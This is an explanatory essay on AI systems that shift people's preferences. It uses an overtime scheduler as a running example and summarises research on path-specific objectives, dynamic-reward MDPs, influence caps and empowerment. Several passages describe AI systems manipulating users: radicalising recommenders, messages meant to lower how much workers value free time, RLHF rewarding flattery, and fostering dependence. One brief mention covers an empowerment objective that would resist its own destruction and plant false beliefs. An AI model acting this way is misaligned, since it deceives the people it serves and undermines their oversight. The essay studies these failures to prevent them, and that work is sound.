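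In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured general values directly. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, and to fill in a values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, minutes later. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain part of the effect.

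*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found a change in preferences. It followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about randomly assigned topics.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI for personal issues, before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
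| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The means people preferred changed, but they may have wanted the same emotional support throughout. In the paper's shorter experiments, five minutes with a chatbot made people rate AI as more supportive than they had expected, so part of the new preference is probably a new belief about what AI can do. Shi and colleagues also asked people what they would choose, but didn't track whom they turned to in everyday life.

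Persuasion often fades, and it doesn't always affect behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that most changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. How much people said they had learned predicted the change in attitudes but not the change in behaviour. A firm therefore can't use opinion studies to work out how many more shifts its workers will accept.

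The firm can get better evidence by choosing at random which workers receive the messages. It can then use the earlier questions about pay and layoffs to help tell a new goal from a new belief.

### Reward the scheduler as if goals had followed their default course

The firm could penalise the scheduler for changing workers in bad ways, but it would then have to write down which goals a worker ought to have. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest removing the system's incentive to cause such changes instead. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their main example is a person's preferences.

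To apply the method, the modeller first marks θ as delicate and chooses a default action, such as making ordinary offers without messages. The next step is to predict what θ would be after the default action. The scheduler's score for any action *a* is then the reward it would bring if θ had this default value and everything else responded to *a* as usual:

ordinary score: E[U(a, θ after a)]

path-specific score: E[U(a, θ after the default action)]

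| Action | Value of a free hour afterwards | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shifts | $40 | 1 | 1 |
| Convenient shifts | $40 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary shifts with messages | $30 | 5 | 1 |
| Convenient shifts with messages | $30 | 7 | 2.5 |

The path-specific score still rewards the scheduler for finding convenient shifts, but not for shifts gained by changing what the worker wants. The diagram for this score has no path from the action through θ to utility, so the scheduler has no incentive to change the worker's preferences. However, convenient shifts get the same score with or without the messages, so a scheduler that already sends them could continue. The firm should break the tie by subtracting a small penalty from the score for each message.

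Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so an agent using it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

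This responsiveness matters if a recession lowers the value of the worker's free time to 20 dollars an hour. The scheduler can start from the new value the following month and offer more overtime, so the method doesn't have to tie workers to their old goals. But the method also accepts changes that the scheduler caused by accident. In one version, the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, sometimes pushed the person in by mistake, and then took advantage of the open path.

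Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a special case of this method. Their recommender, mentioned earlier, is rewarded for predicted clicks. The scheduler could likewise be rewarded for the acceptances that a fixed model of the worker predicts, as long as the firm doesn't train that model on people who have been getting the messages.

### The content-recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that David Krueger and colleagues had built. Neural networks recommended articles on 10 topics to 10 types of user and received a reward for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every few steps, the simulation replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best ones. This favoured networks that made their users more predictable.

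The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. They then changed the scores that decided which networks the simulation copied, in three separate ways: as if preferences had not changed, as if each user's favourite topic had become slightly more popular at each step, and as if users had received random recommendations.

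Across 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed about as much, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

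### What remains when the incentive is gone

The scheduler can have the same kind of side effect. A worker who accepts 2.5 shifts a month instead of 1 sees less of their friends and may come to value free evenings less. A scheduler with a path-specific score neither seeks this change nor avoids it. Side effects could sometimes be large and all in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising, so a recommender could radicalise the user just by accurately picking what interests them.

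The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the environment is stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people are used to influences from many directions. They admit that stability is hard to prove, though one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

Recent experiments on chatbots bear on this assumption. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to recommend anything, and Shi and colleagues let people talk to ChatGPT without giving it a persuasive aim, yet people's values or preferences shifted in both studies. The shift in values faded within minutes, but the shift in preferences was still measurable at the end of a month of daily use. *PRISM-X* (2026) provides some evidence of stability, as 92 percent of 530 people said that instructions for AI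 they had written about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. However, the researchers showed people their old answers before asking, which may have encouraged them to agree. Relying on stability seems reasonable for a tool that people use occasionally, but riskier for a scheduler that arranges their working lives.

The firm also can't measure most of the effects it needs. In the one-month example, it can learn how often workers accept convenient shifts by observing workers who don't get messages. Over several months, the same cause can affect both what a worker is able to do and what they want. Suppose this month's shifts leave the worker tired. Tiredness makes the worker less able to take shifts next month, which should count in the score, but it also changes how much the worker values a free evening, which should not. The firm would need to know what the worker would do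 if their body were tired but their goals had developed as if they were rested, and no experiment can produce such a worker. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects, except within a single time step. Designers can calculate them in a simulation, where they know all the equations, or estimate them by making further assumptions.

The firm also has to decide which variables to mark as delicate. If layoff warnings frighten workers into accepting more shifts, marking only θ as delicate leaves the scheduler free to use them, because the warnings change workers' beliefs about layoffs rather than θ. The firm should therefore mark those beliefs as delicate too. If it also wants the scheduler to tell workers the truth about their jobs, it can require that separately.

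### Choose the default course

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default. The simplest is to assume that θ stays at its present value. Another is to use a rule for how θ normally changes, for example that the value of a free hour falls when unemployment rises. The most principled is to simulate how θ would develop if the scheduler followed a policy the firm trusts, but this requires a good model of the workers.

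The choice of default matters most when conditions are about to change. Suppose the scheduler must allocate a year of overtime just before a recession, either to the worker or to a colleague who accepts 40 percent of offers. If the default keeps the value of the worker's free hour at 40 dollars, the scheduler expects the worker to accept only 10 percent and gives the shifts to the colleague. If the default includes the recession and lowers the value to 20 dollars, the scheduler expects the worker to accept 90 percent. A firm that holds preferences fixed to prevent the scheduler from influencing them can therefore repeat the scheduler's original mistake.

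Every default has some influence on people's goals. Workers may get used to living on less if they never get an offer, or to the extra pay if they get many. Switching off a suspicious feature doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison either. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, and found that several changes in how they interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than from personalisation.

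A baseline of no intervention can also be the wrong target. Kanwal and Tran point out that people's preferences may already be changing in harmful ways, as with addiction, and that an AI might need to intervene to protect their agency. They suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor's influence. For the scheduler, it could be a fair-minded human supervisor who tells workers about the available shifts without pressuring them.

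The workers could help to choose. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed. Someone may be happy to develop new interests by learning about them, but object to being changed by a process they can't see. The firm could ask workers whether they mind accurate comparisons of pay, public praise or a ranking of who works the most overtime, and include in the default only the influences they accept. Workers' answers may change too, and the firm would have to decide whether to use their earlier or later answers.

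### Limit the amount of influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a more direct control, which is to cap how far a system may move people's preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them. If π is the system's policy and π₀ is the baseline, the gap at time *t* is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t) under π], E[θ(t) under π₀])

where *d* is a measure of distance. The gap must never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must not exceed a budget B.

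For the worker, we can measure the gap in dollars per free hour. Suppose δ is 3 dollars and B, which limits the sum of the monthly gaps over a year, is 18 dollars. These limits forbid the messages that lower the value of a free hour by 10 dollars. Weaker messages that lower it by 3 dollars would use up the budget in six months, while a change of 1.50 dollars could last all year. The budget therefore limits how long a change lasts as well as how big it is.

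Unlike a path-specific score, the cap also covers side effects, so convenient shifts that gradually weaken a worker's friendships would count towards it. But the scheduler still has an incentive to change the worker's goals. If the messages lower the value of a free hour from 40 dollars to 37, the worker accepts 18 percent of ordinary shifts instead of 10 percent, so a scheduler whose reward depends on acceptances will cause as much change as the cap allows. The firm can avoid this by using both methods, because the path-specific score removes the incentive and the cap limits accidental changes.

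The formula has two weaknesses. First, δ limits only the size of the gap, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran describe, so the scheduler could use all 3 dollars in the first month. Second, the formula compares averages, so a message that is equally likely to raise or lower the value of a free hour by 10 dollars counts as no influence. The firm should therefore also measure the spread of workers' answers.

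To enforce a cap, the firm needs to know what workers would have wanted under the baseline policy. It can estimate the average by randomly assigning some workers to that policy and regularly asking everyone for the lowest pay they would accept to give up a free hour, though it can't observe the answer for a single worker. If the baseline group values a free hour at 40 dollars and the others value it at 36, the scheduler has exceeded a 3-dollar cap, even if nobody intended it to. A recession that lowered both figures by the same amount would leave the gap unchanged, so the firm wouldn't attribute the recession's effect to the scheduler.

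## Whether to serve earlier, present or later goals

Even if a scheduler has no incentive to change a worker's goals, it still has to choose which version of them to serve. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to disobey either her earlier request or her later one.

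### Why the model can't choose for us

The standard model of sequential decisions in AI is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a probability for each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. A dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) instead has a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each preference state θ the person could be in. The state and θ change together:

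(s(t+1), θ(t+1)) is drawn from T(s(t), θ(t), a(t))

Carroll and colleagues let θ cover anything that affects how a person rates a step, including beliefs and moods, because current methods for learning rewards can't separate these from preferences.

A policy is optimal for a given θ if it has the highest expected total score when R_θ scores every step. If one policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, the modeller can choose that policy. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous, and the modeller has to decide which θ's scores count.

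Making θ part of the state, so that a single function R(s, θ, a) covers every case, doesn't remove this choice, because we still have to decide which θ to put into the function at each step. We could use the person's current θ, but Alice's original rule shows why someone might reject that. Adding the person's whole history to the state, much like the earlier rewriting of a changing goal as a fixed one, doesn't settle it either. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP under any rule for scoring a history, whether the rule favours earlier or later goals.

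### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. His ratings of the two actions depend on which state he is in:

| | Natural Bob | Conspiracy theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 10 | −100 |
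| AI shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans three steps ahead. Its best policy is either never to show him conspiracy theories or always to show them, depending on which version of Bob's goals we use to evaluate the policy.

| Who scores each step | Total if never shown | Total if always shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 |
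| Bob as he is at that step (real-time reward) | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 |

With real-time reward, the system accepts one rating of −100 to get two of +100. With final reward, even the first step counts as +100, because Bob's earlier hatred of it no longer counts.

Maximising initial reward seems safe in Bob's case only because of the preferences he started with. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he loses interest by chance. This effect, called lock-in, can also prevent people from discovering new interests. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions by doing it. A robot that maximises initial reward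 has a reason to block the player from ever putting an onion in a pot.

Most people would probably side with natural Bob. But the paper has a second example with the same numbers, in which Diana is tired and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energetic she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Many people who side with natural Bob would side with energetic Diana, although she becomes energetic only because of the AI's influence. No rule that uses only the numbers can give both answers, so a modeller also needs to know what the goals are about and how they changed.

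Maximising real-time reward can also lead a system to influence a person who would object in every state. Suppose a person in one state rates the system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0, and in another state rates them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states, but influence moves them from the first to the second, where both ratings are higher. Over three steps from the first state, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences them.

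### The would-be poet

In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing the ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step at −10.

Suppose a man wants to be a poet but would stop wanting it once he became one. An assistant that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it serves the goal he started with. Carroll and colleagues use this case against the idea that an AI system which ignores changes in a person's goals (θ) won't influence them. The assistant gains nothing from his change of heart, but making him a poet causes it. If we change the example so that the poet's life is more unpleasant, the result can be arbitrarily bad by his real-time ratings.

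Final reward does no better here, because its best policy is to keep him writing until just before the end and then let him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of the years that he hated at the time. Real-time reward gives the most sensible answer, which is to leave him alone.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system. Several refer to a person's natural course, which is how θ would develop if the system did nothing.

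| Objective | What the AI maximises | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total, with each step scored by the person's goals at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | It pays to turn people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The total, with every step scored by the goals the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can choose its own judge; it manipulates Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
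| Initial reward | The total, with every step scored by the goals the person started with | Changing the person can't change the scoring | Lock-in; it can still change people, as with the poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The total, with each step scored by the goals the person would probably have had by then without the AI | People can develop, so there is less lock-in | No help in improving on the natural course; it still pushes the poet into poetry |
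| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural course unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | It also rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step's reward, scored by current goals | The AI can't plan to profit from changing someone | Some influence pays off immediately; the AI is also less capable |
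| Privileged reward | The total, with every step scored by one chosen set of goals | Some goals may be better informed or wiser | Someone has to choose them, and the AI may still lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | No total; it looks for a policy that every reachable θ rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | No version of the person loses out | Inaction is often the only policy that qualifies |

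Under simplifying assumptions, existing systems resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender on clicks is close to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, so a model can earn more reward by flattering or persuading them in the response. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations is close to initial reward.

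ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, but it allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both would agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. Such agreement is probably rare, and Kanwal and Tran object that in real situations ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

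### Planning further ahead, or less far

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by choosing how many steps ahead a system plans. With real-time reward, Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead:

| Steps planned | Never shown | Always shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person can change once and never changes back. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. The initial loss of reward is fixed, so it matters less the longer the benefits continue. Planning further ahead also lets a system carry out plans that need many steps, such as gradually making someone dependent on it.

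But a short horizon encourages other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which brings a click now and makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that optimises only one step ahead uses clickbait because its objective leaves out that later loss. Longer horizons include the loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying them.

There may also be no simple threshold in horizon length. In one constructed example, influencing the person gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Inaction gives 1 per step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence the person.

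It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose the scheduler chooses each offer separately, picking the one it predicts will lead to the most accepted shifts over the next year. If the vendor keeps retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole year, even though it never compares sequences of offers. Carroll and colleagues make this argument about recommenders trained to maximise the length of a viewing session.

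### When the recession changed the goal

Unlike Bob, who changes because of the AI, the overtime worker can have goals that change because of the economy. Suppose the scheduler plans for one boom year followed by two recession years, with 30 shifts available each year. As before, a shift is worth −40 dollars by the boom goals and +40 dollars by the recession goals, and the scheduler can't affect the worker's goals.

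| Plan | Scored by boom goals | Scored by recession goals | Scored by each year's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Overtime in the recession only | −$2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Overtime every year | −$3,600 | $3,600 | $1,200 |

Optimizing the initial reward gives the worker no overtime, which was the scheduler's original mistake. Optimizing the final reward gives overtime every year, including 30 unwanted shifts in the boom. Optimizing the real-time reward gives overtime only in the recession, which seems right. The myopic and constrained versions give the same result, as long as working the shifts doesn't change what the worker wants.

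ParetoUD does surprisingly badly for a rule meant to protect the worker's goals at every stage. If inaction means offering no overtime, any plan that includes a shift scores below zero by the worker's earlier goals, from the boom. That is enough to rule the plan out, so the worker gets no overtime in the recession.

Real-time reward works better here than it did with Bob because the scheduler can't cause a recession. If the scheduler could send frightening messages about layoffs, real-time reward would give it an incentive to do so. Natural shifts reward gives the same plan without that incentive, because the recession would have changed the worker's goals even without the scheduler. The path-specific score in the previous section works similarly. For a firm whose workers face a recession, natural shifts reward is the best starting point of the eight, provided the firm can predict what workers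 would want without the scheduler.

The firm may also be able to remove some of the conflict by asking the worker to rate overtime in a recession separately from overtime in a boom, since a reward function can depend on the state. If the worker says during the boom, "Offer me shifts if my household's income falls", even initial reward gives the right plan. The two sets of goals conflict only if the worker, thinking about a recession in advance, would still refuse the shifts. However, people may be wrong about what they will want, and the firm can't ask about every possible condition.

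### Give each self a weight

During the recession, the worker may wish they had worked more in the boom and saved the money. It would be odd to ignore this regret completely, or to let it decide everything. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should decide using a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. The weights can depend on how much the person has in common with each self. Past selves may also deserve some weight if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

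Suppose the worker in the recession gives a weight of 0.6 to the present self, 0.1 to the self of the last boom and 0.3 to the self of the next. A shift is then worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40, or 8 dollars, so the scheduler should offer it. If the present self had less than half the weight, the scheduler should not offer it.

This calculation assumes that a dollar matters equally to each self. If the household's income has fallen and a dollar now matters 1.67 times as much, the present self needs only 37.5 percent of the weight. People disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Carroll and colleagues add that each self would have a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could rate conspiracy theories at −1,000 to protect himself, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and the exaggeration could continue indefinitely.

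Multiplying the selves' utilities instead of adding them avoids part of this problem. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, use the example of an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, they record how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, then multiply all these numbers together, as if each friend at each date were a separate person. For the worker, suppose one plan gives the boom self 9 units of satisfaction and the recession self 1, while another gives each 5. Both plans add up to 10, but their products are 9 and 25, so multiplying favours the balanced plan. Doubling one self's scale would double both products and leave the ranking unchanged. The firm would still have to decide what counts as zero for each self.

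Neither method is safe if the AI can affect which future self will exist. Any weight on future selves gives the AI a reason to bring about one whose goals are easy to satisfy, so the firm would have to predict what the future selves would want if the AI had not influenced them.

### Ask people how they want to change

The worker may also have preferences about which goals to have. Franklin and colleagues call these meta-preferences, and give the example of people who wish they didn't have sexist or racist instincts. A worker could want every available shift in a recession, yet dislike having become someone who puts work before family. A scheduler based only on which shifts the worker accepts would miss that dislike.

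Meta-preferences express what people want on reflection, but Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also say that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, not when they are calm and fully informed. Preferring to trust the calm version is itself a meta-preference. Alice's rule about fast food has the same problem, because it was a preference about her later preferences and she has now changed her mind about it.

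The DR-MDP can't represent such views explicitly, because its reward functions score actions and states but not changes from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to let people rate those changes too. A worker could then accept a change if the economy caused it but reject the same change if anxious messages caused it.

One limit that Kanwal and Tran place on a policy is reflective endorsement, which caps how dissatisfied people may be when they look back at the end. This protects the poet if he still hates his life then. But it relies on final goals, so it has the same weakness as final reward, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse everything that happened to him.

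Another limit is inner coherence, which caps the total conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Suppose the worker's practical goals would lead them to accept 90 percent of shifts, and their values only 10 percent. This conflict is 0.37 nats by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest. If the firm checks every month and allows a total of 2 nats a year, it has to reduce the conflict before the sixth check. But if the recession is causing the conflict, the scheduler may be unable to stay within the limit. The scheduler could also reduce the conflict by weakening the worker's commitment to family, which would satisfy the limit just as well as offering fewer shifts.

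Kanwal and Tran therefore combine these limits with the cap on influence from the previous section and a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. Together, these rules would stop a scheduler from talking workers out of their values or exaggerating the risk of layoffs. They would not help workers whose values the recession itself has weakened.

### When hardship lowers what people ask for

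In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to describe adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's desires. Someone who loses the use of their legs and decides to take up chess is making a sensible, deliberate change, whereas the fox doesn't notice that its desires have changed.

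The economist Amartya Sen saw a problem with any method that measures welfare by satisfaction. People who have been poor or mistreated for a long time often learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so they can look well off by their own standards. Sen cited a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a severe famine began. Widows were generally more deprived than widowers, but hardly any of them said their health was poor or indifferent, while nearly half of the widowers did. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for decades. Women there earned less than men and never got promoted, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were.

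The scheduler could make such a situation worse by serving the worker's new goal faithfully. In the recession, the worker values a free hour at 20 dollars, so the firm can cut the pay for a four-hour shift from 120 dollars to 100. The worker still accepts, and is 20 dollars better off by the new goal, though 60 dollars worse off by the old one. The household then needs more shifts to earn the same amount. The worker sees less of their friends, free evenings become less enjoyable, and the value of a free hour falls again. At each step, the firm correctly infers from its data that the worker will accept less.

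None of the objectives based on the worker's current goals detects this. Natural shifts reward doesn't either, because the recession was part of the natural course. Kanwal and Tran see the same weakness of a no-intervention baseline in cases of addiction.

Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. People remain free not to use them. Similarly, an employer can't pay less than the minimum wage even if a worker agrees to it. The firm could likewise set a minimum overtime rate and guarantee a number of free evenings, then let the scheduler follow each worker's wishes above those minimums.

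Overriding a worker's stated wish for overtime risks paternalism. The worker may be right, and outsiders can easily mistake an unfamiliar choice for a damaged one. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, arguing that it is often reasonable to want what one can get. It is therefore better for the firm to look at how the goal formed than at how odd it seems. The firm could test the goal by offering the worker the old pay and a secure income again for a few months. If the value the worker places on a free hour recovers, the firm should not treat the lower figure as what the worker really wants. If it doesn't, the test shows little, because habits formed in hardship can outlast the hardship.

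### Follow rules that suit the role

The firm could also stop having the scheduler maximise anyone's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences can't be the target for AI systems with a broad role, since they change and depend on context. They propose that such systems follow standards suited to their social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They say the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, so that systems can be useful to people with different values.

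The fair-minded supervisor suggested earlier as a baseline would not need a theory of how people change to arrange overtime. They would announce every shift, be honest about the risk of layoffs, and not hold past refusals against anyone. A scheduler that followed these rules would have offered the worker overtime in the recession without needing to infer that anything had changed.

Such rules work best where people already agree about how to do the job well. They help less with Alice, because good assistants might disagree about whether to order her fast food. The negotiations may also be unequal. In a recession, workers who fear for their jobs may agree to rules they would have rejected in a boom, so adaptive preferences can affect the rules too. A firm could reduce this risk by agreeing on the rules with its workers in a boom and requiring their consent to change them.

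### Keep many goals within reach

Sen's broader proposal was to judge people's situations by what they are able to do and be, instead of by how satisfied they are. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn this idea into an objective for an AI system that never tries to learn what anyone actually wants. The system considers many goals a person might have, and for each one it estimates the probability C that the person would achieve it, counting later success for less. The person's power, in bits, is

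I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Because C is squared, two certain options count for more than four with a 50 percent chance each. Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent of two, though any exponent above one would have this effect.

Suppose the worker has only two possible goals for an evening, to be at home or to earn overtime pay. If the scheduler never offers the shift, the worker can achieve only the first and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. If it asks the worker and follows the answer, the worker can achieve either goal and has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the worker presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time, power falls to log₂ (0.81 + 0.81), or 0.70 bits. These figures are the same in a boom and a recession. The scheduler therefore keeps asking throughout the boom, even if the worker refuses every time, and the worker can accept as soon as the recession begins.

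Heitzig and Potham derive several other sensible behaviours from the formula. The system shouldn't offer so many options that people choose badly. For someone who is moderately consistent (β = 2, if achieving the goal is worth 1), the best number of options is about six. The system should also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, where people make mistakes 10 percent of the time, the best policy is to ask once before acting.

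When the system adds up power across people, it gives the most weight to those who have the least. This matters for overtime, because a shift offered to one worker may be unavailable to another. A parameter ξ sets how strong this weighting is. If ξ is 2, no benefit to three colleagues who already have 1 bit of power each can outweigh taking away one worker's only choice, which reduces that worker from 1 bit to 0. A firm might find this too strict when it has few shifts to share out.

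This approach deals better with adaptive preferences than the others, because a person who has stopped asking for something still gains power when it becomes available. But the system estimates people's power using a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave, and mistakes in either could make the estimate wrong. Heitzig and Potham also expect some unwelcome behaviour. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and it would probably prevent people from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. They proved their results for small, simplified situations, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws before anyone relies on the method.

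A system that ignores people's actual goals may also be less useful. A worker who wants evenings at home gains little from a scheduler that gives equal weight to keeping fifty other options open. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight. If the scheduler estimates a 90 percent chance that the worker wants the evening and a 10 percent chance that they want the shift, deciding for the worker scores 0.9 before the logarithm is taken, and asking scores 1. The difference is small, but sending a message also takes little effort.

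## How to keep the model current as conditions shift

The firm's estimate of the worker's goals will go out of date, whichever of those goals it decides to serve. The firm can retrain the scheduler more often, but how much that helps depends on how quickly the worker adapts to new conditions and whether the scheduler slows that adaptation.

### How far behind people and models fall

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model this with three quantities that change over time. E is the environment, represented by the values that would serve people best under current conditions. V is the values a person actually holds, and plays much the same role as θ. M is an AI assistant's model of those values. In each time step, M and V change as follows:

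M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t))

The assistant's learning rate, λ, is the share of the gap between M and V that it closes in one step. The person's learning rate, w, is the share of the distance to E that they close through experience. The assistant's pull, α, is how strongly it draws the person back towards M, which reflects past values. The full model also includes influence from friends and some random exploration, but these don't change the average lag when everyone faces the same environment.

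Suppose E moves by a constant amount *v* in every step. V and M eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind E. For M to move by *v*, λ(V − M) must equal *v*, so the gap between person and assistant is *v*/λ. The person's learning must move V by *v* and also offset the assistant's backward pull of α*v*/λ, so the person trails the environment by (1 + α/λ)*v*/w. The assistant trails it by that distance plus *v*/λ.

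The paper's default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. With these, the person trails the environment by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull on them. The assistant trails the environment by 50 steps' worth, 10 more than the person.

In the overtime worker's case, suppose each step is a week and rising rents lower the most suitable value of a free hour by 10 cents a week. The worker's own valuation ends up 4 dollars too high and the scheduler's estimate 5 dollars too high. If the firm checks the estimate by asking the worker, it finds an error of only 1 dollar and may well conclude that the model is nearly current. If the pull were five times as strong, the worker's valuation would be 12 dollars too high, but the firm would still find an error of 1 dollar, because α doesn't appear in the formula for the gap.

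People in the model make the same mistake as the firm. They use the assistant with probability exp(−5d²), where *d* is the distance between V and M, so they judge it by how closely it agrees with them. If the environment drifts by 0.01 units per step, five times the default speed, *d* is 0.1 and people use the assistant 95 percent of the time. Under the paper's utility formula, exp(−2 × squared distance from E), the assistant achieves 61 percent of the best possible utility on the tasks they give it. A person with no such pull, acting alone, would achieve 92 percent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

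A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape. If λ were only 0.02, the gap at this speed would be 0.5 and use would fall to 29 percent, so the developer could at least tell that something was wrong. But if flattery hid 90 percent of the squared gap from users, use would stay at 88 percent.

The lag also grows if people learn about their conditions through the assistant. Suppose half of what the worker hears about layoffs and wages comes through the scheduling app and reflects its outdated model. The worker's direct learning then falls to 0.025 and the effective pull rises to 0.125, so the worker trails by 90 steps instead of 40.

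Conditions may change more slowly too. In one extension of the model, E moves towards people's average values, much as employers might set normal hours by what their staff accept. If E closes 5 percent of that distance per step, it changes at a third of the speed that outside forces alone would produce, compared with half without the assistant's pull.

### Recovery from a sudden shock

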